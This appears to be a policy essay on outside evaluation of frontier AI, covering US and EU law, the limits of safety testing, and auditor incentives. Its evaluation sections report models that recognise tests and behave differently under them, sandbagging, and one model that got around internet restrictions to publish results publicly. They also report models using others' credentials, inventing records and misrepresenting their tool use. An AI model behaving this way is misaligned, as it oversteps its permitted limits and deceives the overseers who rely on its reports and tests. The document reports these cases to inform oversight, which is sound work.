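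The accord that six company leaders signed with Trump in September promises outside checks but provides no means of enforcing them. NPR reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes these measures as largely voluntary, though the accord leaves room for regulation later.

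The accord may still have had some effect. ITPro reported that OpenAI cited it when announcing its November agreements with evaluators. But OpenAI negotiated the terms of each agreement. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies are doing is good but rests only on their goodwill.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would replace much of this goodwill with legal duties. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and divides their developers by size. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and pay an outside auditor to check each year that the developer had followed it.

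A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private verifier licensed by the government, much like those in Hadfield and Clark's proposal. The annual auditor checks whether the company kept to its framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough.

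"Good enough" means that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Under this standard, two verifiers could agree about a model's dangers but disagree about whether to approve its safeguards, because one expected the model to cure more diseases.

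The definition does block one argument from marginal risk. It exempts information that people can easily find in a source other than an AI foundation model, so a developer couldn't use this exemption by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. Its lawyers might instead argue that the rival's chatbot makes the information publicly available, since help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available".

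The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer couldn't ask for changes first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the IVO another seven to say whether that was adequate. A developer that failed to reply could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. But the text leaves it to later regulations to specify when a developer must carry out a recommendation.

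If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making new findings. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

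The bill also includes safeguards against abuse. A developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, and could challenge a final order in court. But no court could review a provisional order before a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official might get around this by giving a different reason, such as keeping a technology from foreign rivals.

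King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, and Fathom praise the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. But this flexibility would delay assessments. The government would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable IVO got its licence to hire one. Even if everyone met the deadlines, the first compulsory assessment might come about 18 months after enactment.

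The bill's future is uncertain. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Trahan has since been rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

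They disagree partly over state laws. The July bill would bar states, with no end date, from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Trahan's outline of 19 November would keep state laws that protect the public more, but she had not published the new text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

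Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their House majority is enough to pass a bill there, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 more senators.

### Anthropic's draft and other bills

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that evaluators under the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that they would need no licence and could certify themselves as qualified, and that the department could never set standards for them.

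The department would have to convince a federal judge in Washington to block a model, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

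Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended this approach in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that halting a model is a substantial power that needs safeguards against abuse, and that courts can act quickly, as they do in workplace-safety emergencies. Thezvi replies that a workplace accident does limited damage, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so he would stop the model first and argue afterwards.

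Much depends on how fast a judge could rule and how much evidence the department would have by then. Most of what it knew about a model might come from the evaluator, whose opinion the judge would have no duty to respect. If the department was fairly sure of a danger but couldn't yet prove it, the department would probably lose and the model would stay available.

It is also unclear how far the draft would limit other agencies. The News reported in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* that it bars every other department and official from suspending a model, but Cimino said that it doesn't replace the government's national-security powers or export controls. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic plans to rewrite the parts on state laws. Cimino promised further proposals on requirements for evaluators.

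Another bill, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system after a serious incident. It is in the House Homeland Security Committee. It covers a system only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this would exclude an entirely new model on the day of its release. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach.

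Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing a bipartisan safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said that this bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

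### State laws and the lawsuits against OpenAI

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes developers publish their safety practices and holds them to what they publish, but it doesn't require an outside audit. *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic said this would keep companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Outsiders can therefore put more trust in a published promise, though a developer can still choose to promise less.

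Illinois's frontier AI law requires third-party audits, while those in California and New York do not, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has a law about independent verification organizations (IVOs), but it imposes no requirements. An annual audit need not include a test of each new model before its release, so even the Illinois law may let a developer release a model before anyone outside the company has tested it.

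States can also go to court. California's November suit against OpenAI describes the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. California has not yet proved its allegations. A court can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify, so a lawsuit can produce evidence that no evaluator could get by asking, but that evidence usually emerges long after the decision in question.

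Eight other states suing OpenAI want a court to halt its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to thezvi. If a judge agreed, the halt could be more drastic than an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, which would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it.

### The EU's binding Act and voluntary Code

A developer that hasn't signed the EU's Code of Practice must still comply with the AI Act, which is binding law, but it can argue that its own tests are enough. The duty to bring in outside evaluators is therefore weaker than it appears in the Code. It is weakened further by the Code's exceptions for similar models and for developers that look for outside evaluators but can't find any.

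The Commission has stronger powers. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the Act. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. This gives developers a reason to take the Commission's questions seriously, but they don't need its approval before releasing a model.

The European AI Office planned a workshop in July 2026 on its standards for outside evaluators. The standards are for evaluators that developers hire under the Code, not for experts that the Commission appoints. They could still gain some legal force indirectly if the Office refused to accept an unqualified evaluator's work as evidence that a developer had complied with the Act.

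### Nobody has to decide before the release

Sexton identifies a gap in the FRONTIER Act and the June draft that preceded it, the Great American AI Act. Both bills would create checks, but neither would require an IVO or the government to decide before a model's release whether to block it.

The text of the FRONTIER Act supports this. A developer must describe how it decides whether to release a model, but it makes the decision itself. It must publish its test results and say to what extent it used third parties, but it can do both on launch day. The IVO's reports are not timed to releases. If an IVO reported on 1 January and the developer released a new model on 15 January, the next regular report might not come until 1 July, five and a half months after the public got the model.

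An alert IVO could act sooner. It would have ongoing access to the company, and it would have to send a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that new capabilities had made its earlier approval invalid. The government could also demand an extra assessment at any time. These powers would allow a timely check, but the developer could lawfully release the model without one if the IVO was busy elsewhere and no official asked for an assessment.

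The bill also puts the burden of uncertainty on the government. Suppose an IVO thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's safeguards will fail badly, and needs another month to find out. It might call the safeguards inadequate, but it could hardly say a catastrophe was imminent, so the Secretary would have weak grounds for an emergency order. Under the review Sexton wants, the developer would have to wait until someone had judged the model safe to release.

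Sexton's approach would catch more dangers and cause more delays, and the delays would be worst where qualified evaluators are scarcest. A compromise would be to copy American merger law, under which companies must notify the government of a large deal and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. A developer could give notice of a release and go ahead after a fixed period unless the government objected. The June order already allows for up to 30 days of government access, so Congress would mainly need to make the period compulsory, extend it beyond cyber capabilities and name someone who must give an answer by the deadline.

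## The view that evaluation science is not ready to validate a release

A law can require a developer to wait for an evaluation without making the result reliable. Some researchers doubt that anyone could yet certify a frontier model as safe, even an honest evaluator with full access and plenty of time. They give three reasons: a model may behave differently outside the test, the test may fail to reveal an ability the model has, and the model may recognise the test and change its behaviour. Each problem needs its own remedy. For instance, giving a model more computing power may reveal a hidden ability, but it won't make an artificial scenario more realistic.

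### From the test to real use

Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who works on AI evaluation, thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. She argues that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest systems well, and that evaluating several interacting agents adds many more sources of variation.

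The best evidence on how well tests predict behaviour comes from OpenAI, which can compare its forecasts with what later happened in ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several models in the GPT-5 series, from producing forbidden sexual content to deceiving users about the tools a model had used.

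A standard test, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was about as accurate as chance at predicting whether rates of forbidden content would rise or fall. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, and the test correctly predicted the direction in seven of them.

The researchers also tried a more realistic method. They took real conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the new model reply instead. By counting how often those replies went wrong, they predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases.

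The researchers' method is good evidence that prediction isn't hopeless, but it still made large errors. In "calculator hacking", for example, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that its rates would match the previous model's.

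An error of that size may be tolerable for a nuisance that the developer can fix later. Catastrophic failures are harder to forecast because they are rare. Williams and colleagues describe a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a failure, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten of them daily.

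Outside evaluators are further limited because developers usually can't share private conversations with them, as OpenAI acknowledges. When Williams and colleagues used public chats from 2023 and 2024 instead, they correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would behave better. That is better than chance, but a weak basis for approving a release.

Tests can also miss problems when a new model works differently from earlier ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that the company's existing tests had not revealed. In one case, it was told to post its results only on Slack, but it got around restrictions on its internet access and published them on a public website. Earlier models had given up at such obstacles. OpenAI suspended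 access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before letting staff use the model again.

### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

If a model fails a hacking test, it may be unable to hack, or the testers may have stopped too early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), examines how much stopping early matters. The team ran six models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cyber tests, covering 12 models in all. They used simple methods, letting the models work for longer, condensing the record of earlier work when it grew too long, and allowing repeated answers.

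The amount of work can be measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The table shows what happened when the researchers raised the usual token limit.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Raised limit | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
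| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks already had generous limits, which may explain their small gains. But the medical scores hardly changed even with about 600 times as many tokens, so tight limits do not always explain a low score. The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

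The models also got credit if any of their answers was right, and in half the runs they learned at once whether each answer was correct. These conditions are realistic for hacking, since an attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked, but less realistic for designing a biological weapon, where finding out whether a design works might take months in a laboratory.

A low token limit is therefore most misleading in cyber tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at the lower limit could have honestly reported a result that was too low by a factor of about seven. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert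 roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

An attacker needs only a larger token budget to get these gains, with no special skill, and it is unclear where the gains end. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If that pattern continued, repeating the gain from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would take another twentyfold increase, to 1 billion tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models in one set of hacking tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

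This also complicates comparisons with rival models, because newer models make better use of a large budget. Two models could look equally capable when tested on a small budget, even though the newer one would far outperform the older on a large one.

A model sometimes fails a test for reasons unrelated to the ability that testers want to measure. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against industrial machinery. The model got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. A newer version of the model later completed the whole attack, according to McFadyen and colleagues. Further training may explain the improvement, so the later success doesn't prove that the first version already had the ability, but anyone reassured by the first result would soon have had to reconsider.

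Developers run into the same difficulty. Anthropic tried to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 could plan harmful actions rare enough to escape testing. It concluded that it had brought out too little of the model's ability to put much confidence in the result, and it had no other test ready. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from June 2025, concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

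A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic looked for this in Opus 4.6 and found no clear instances. But *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes the company acknowledging that its check could easily have missed a subtle case. A larger budget would not solve this problem, because it helps only if the model is trying.

### Models that recognise tests

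Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, makes the most pessimistic argument in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. He predicts that models will soon understand their situation so well that no experiment could show how they would act if humans couldn't control them. Alignment scores would keep rising whether or not the models had become safer. He suspects that reassuring results may not deserve any trust once models are more capable than today's, which is when evidence of safety will matter most.

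Selsam is making a prediction and offers no measurements of how often models recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to identify which were tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

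These scores may overstate how often a model would notice a test without prompting, because asking about tests raises the possibility. They could also be too low if a model hid that it had recognized a test. But the traditional tests that developers use seem especially easy to spot. When Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work, it classified as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests and 5.4% of those from real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question.

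A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to safety warnings in a test and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the test. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

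The explanation seems to be that the models often misunderstood the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should heed the warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use, because the test cases in that comparison only roughly matched the real ones.

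The test made these models look less safe than they were, which is the opposite of what Selsam fears. Other research is also somewhat reassuring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they mention that they are being tested.

A newer model may be different. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a few days' work on a single task. Still, a model that cheats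 less when told it is being tested would make tests too reassuring, and Fable 5.2 is one of the most capable models available.

There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests, but much weaker evidence that this makes them look safer than they are. If it did, checks could become much less informative. In the earlier example, 80% of unsafe releases failed the stricter check and 15% failed the weaker one. If an unsafe model had an 80% chance of recognising the stricter check and always behaved well when it did, 16% of unsafe releases would fail it (0.8 × 0.2), almost the same as for the weaker check. A pass would then lower the outsider's estimate of danger from 10% to only 9.4%, even though the evaluators had worked just as hard.

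### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research faced this problem in January 2026, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card includes a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. Apollo received early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January. In preliminary tests, it found no instances of egregious misalignment, but the model frequently mentioned that it might be in a test.

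Apollo decided that it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. According to the summary, Apollo's testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

Short testing periods make such an outcome more likely, but Apollo needed the time to design better experiments, because another month of the same tests would only have produced more results it couldn't interpret.

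UK AISI had similar doubts about the same model but still reported its findings on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It warned that the model might behave differently in real use, that it might commit sabotage too rarely for the tests to detect, and that the tests covered only a limited number of scenarios. This choice and Apollo's refusal are both defensible. A result with warnings gives careful readers more information, but others may repeat it without the warnings. Apollo's refusal made it much harder to present "no egregious misalignment" as a pass.

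Anthropic's investigation of its model Opus 4.6 suggests that evaluators can't eliminate test awareness by discarding the tests in which a model mentions being tested. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted less often than other recent models did, but Anthropic found high rates of awareness that the model didn't mention. An evaluator who relied on the model's comments would have thought that test awareness was declining.

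The uncertainty has probably grown since. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Apollo's current work inside OpenAI may handle the uncertainty better because, according to thezvi, Apollo's reports will list the questions it couldn't assess.

### Why danger is easier to show than safety

Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce and chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient. But he thinks they are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Stosz speaks for evaluators, so he has some interest in defending their work, but the alternatives do look worse. Without tests, an outsider would have to rely on the developer's word or wait to see what happened after the release. Still,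 the best evidence may not be good enough to justify a particular release.

Mallen doubts how far results carry over, but he thinks some findings are strong. He sees good evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing it to serve some very long-term goal beyond that task. This would be reassuring about one of the worst possibilities, but it wouldn't show that the next generation will be the same or that criminals can't misuse the current one.

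Evaluators can also make their tests harder to distinguish from real use. In a study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. Another approach is to adjust the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used this method to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators would need white-box access to do this.

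The strongest reply to the sceptics is that a test can reveal a dangerous ability even if it can't prove that a model is safe. A model that breaks into a realistic computer network has the ability to do so, even if the test didn't bring out everything it can do. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have used too small a budget or the wrong tools.

Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous ability, and that a test detects the ability in 40% of the models that have it but raises a false alarm for only 1% of the others. If the test detects the ability, the probability that the model has it rises from 10% to 82%. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls only to 6.3%. A regulator could reasonably use such a test to stop releases while refusing to accept a pass as grounds for approving them, because most dangerous models would pass.

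The asymmetry is weaker for behaviour than for ability. A model can't accidentally carry out a long cyberattack, but it can behave badly in a test because it has misunderstood the purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen found, or because it has worked out that nothing real is at stake. Evaluators should therefore check whether bad behaviour also appears in more realistic settings before treating it as proof of danger.

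OpenAI now uses AI agents to search for failures in its models. The agents have found models using credentials that weren't theirs and inventing records without telling the user, Infobae reports. Such a search can show that a model can fail in a certain way, but not how often it does so in real use, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* points out. OpenAI therefore combines it with fixed tests and with monitoring during training and internal use, and considers the combination stronger evidence than any one method. The combination helps most if the methods have different blind spots. If a model can recognise both the fixed tests and the searching agents, passing both is little more evidence than passing one.

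Evaluators can sometimes make a fairly convincing case that an ability is absent. If a model fails even the easy steps of a task, and its results stop improving long before the budget runs out, it is probably well short of being dangerous. UK AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which such a failure is informative. But this approach is mostly useful for weaker models, and evaluators can't draw the same conclusion about a frontier model whose results are still improving when the budget runs out.

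A developer that assumes its model is dangerous and protects it accordingly does not have to prove that an ability is absent. The release then depends on the safeguards, and the same asymmetry applies to them, as the jailbreak contests showed. OpenAI's answer is to begin with limited, closely monitored use and pause if something goes wrong. This is sensible for failures that people notice quickly and can reverse. It would not help if the first serious failure were a catastrophe, or if the developer had already let the public download the model.

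## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Even a good test can mislead outsiders if the person running it would lose work by reporting bad results. Developers usually choose their own evaluators, decide which of them will see the next model, and pay some of them. There seems to be no good measurement of how much this affects findings about AI, since that would require a second, trustworthy assessment of the same models. Economists have made such comparisons in other industries, where they could check auditors' reports against actual smokestack emissions.

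### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, made highly polluting plants submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and send the results to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence.

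*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

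With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
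- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The colleges also re-measured some plants in the ordinary system. The plants' auditors had reported that 7% of airborne particle readings were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. An auditor inventing a reading had good reason to choose one in that band, since it would be legal but not suspiciously low.

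The table covers all the pollutants that the researchers compared.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| False passes, as a share of all readings | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Chance that a passing reading was really over the limit | 34% | 8% |

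The reform cut false passes by about 80%. The last row assumes that auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was under. In the ordinary system, 44% of readings were actually over the limit, and a pass lowered the regulator's estimate of that chance only to 34%. Those audits were close to a nominal check, even though certified professionals had signed the reports.

Duflo and colleagues found that the 15 audit firms that worked under both systems in the second year reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed system, which suggests that the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors. This is the most important result for other industries because it suggests that an evaluator's good reputation is not enough to ensure honest reports. The same firm can behave quite differently depending on who hires it and who checks its work.

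Average pollution in the reformed group also fell modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the drop came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because honest reports put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity more than 70% of the time when pollution was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was only slightly over.

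The experiment can't show which parts of the reform were effective, because all the reformed plants got every part. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers didn't randomise it. They also doubt that some parts would work alone. A randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody re-checks the readings, and when plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts business even with re-checks. The colleges might also have started colluding with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer than two years.

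### Garages and rating agencies

Gujarat's plants could choose among auditors. Whether competition would punish dishonest auditors depends on what the plants want from an audit.

Car owners in New York State want their cars to pass the emissions test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million of these tests at 11,423 licensed garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each extra competitor, up to about the sixth, made garages more lenient. Differences between the cars are very unlikely to explain this, and competition had a stronger effect on the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate.

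New garages were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition. They had few regular customers, and where the state fixed the price of a test, they couldn't attract more by charging less, so leniency was one of the few things they could offer. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave had less need to be lenient.

Most of these garages also service and repair cars and don't depend on test fees. A loyal customer can bring in thousands of dollars a year. A rule that covered only who paid for the test would leave the larger conflict of interest in place.

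Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluation because they are forecasts. An agency judges how likely a company is to repay its debts, the company pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the market until Fitch grew from issuing less than 10% of ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study the effect of competition.

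As Fitch's share of the ratings in an industry grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings there, and their ratings predicted default less well. Companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with good ones where Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was large.

Becker and Milbourn think reputation may explain this. Defaults are rare and can come years after a rating, so investors are slow to find out that an agency has become careless. An agency that expects large profits for decades still has a reason to protect its reputation. If competition reduces those future profits, the agency has less to lose from a lenient rating today. AI evaluators may get even slower feedback on catastrophic risks.

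This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because nobody assigned Fitch to industries at random. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule out other explanations, for instance by predicting Fitch's later growth from its market share in 1995 alone. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) added controls for differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated governments' debt higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

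Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies rating the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

### When competition makes certifiers reveal more

In the economic model from Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, while a certifier with no competitors reveals almost nothing.

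For example, suppose sellers have goods worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and only the seller knows what each is worth. Buyers assume that a good without a certificate is worthless, because a seller whose good was worth anything would have got one. A monopoly certifier can then sell a certificate stating only that a good meets a minimum standard, and set that standard so low that every good meets it. Buyers learn nothing from the certificate, so they pay $50 for a certified good, the average value, and the certifier can charge the seller almost all of that.

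Now a second certifier offers to publish a good's exact value for $10. The seller of a $90 good can keep $80 instead of almost nothing, so sellers of the best goods switch first. The average value of the goods with the vague certificate then falls, buyers pay less for them, and sellers of the next-best goods have a reason to switch too. This repeats until the vague certificate is worth nothing.

Lizzeri's result is consistent with the evidence from the garages, because his certifiers work under different conditions. They measure quality perfectly and publicly commit to a disclosure rule they can't secretly break, whereas a lenient garage hides its leniency from the state. In Lizzeri's model, better results also bring higher prices, so sellers of good products want a strict certifier. A car owner gains nothing by exceeding the passing standard, and the state, which relies on the test, isn't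 the customer.

AI evaluation currently looks more like the garages. A release decision usually needs a pass, and outsiders can seldom tell how strict the evaluator was. That could change if evaluators published how often they miss planted faults, and if large customers or insurers then paid more for models that passed stricter tests. Developers with safe models would have a reason to seek demanding evaluators. They would have less reason if customers cared mainly about price and speed, as they might, because most people harmed by a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers.

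### Showing only the best result

A developer can get a misleading result from honest evaluators by hiring several and publishing only the report it likes best.

In the opening example, the stricter check failed 80% of unsafe releases and 10% of safe ones, so a pass lowered the chance of danger from 10% to 2.4%. If the developer asks three evaluators whose errors are independent, an unsafe model has a 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% chance of passing at least one of them, instead of 20%. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least one. The chance of danger after a published pass is then

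(0.1 × 0.488) / (0.1 × 0.488 + 0.9 × 0.999) ≈ 5.1%

This is more than twice as high, although each evaluator did the same work as before. With ten evaluators it would be 9.0%, which is hardly better than no check. An unsafe model would need five attempts on average to get a pass. Brundage and colleagues put the lowest price of a limited audit at $300,000, so five attempts would cost about $1.5 million, which a company with billions in revenue could easily afford.

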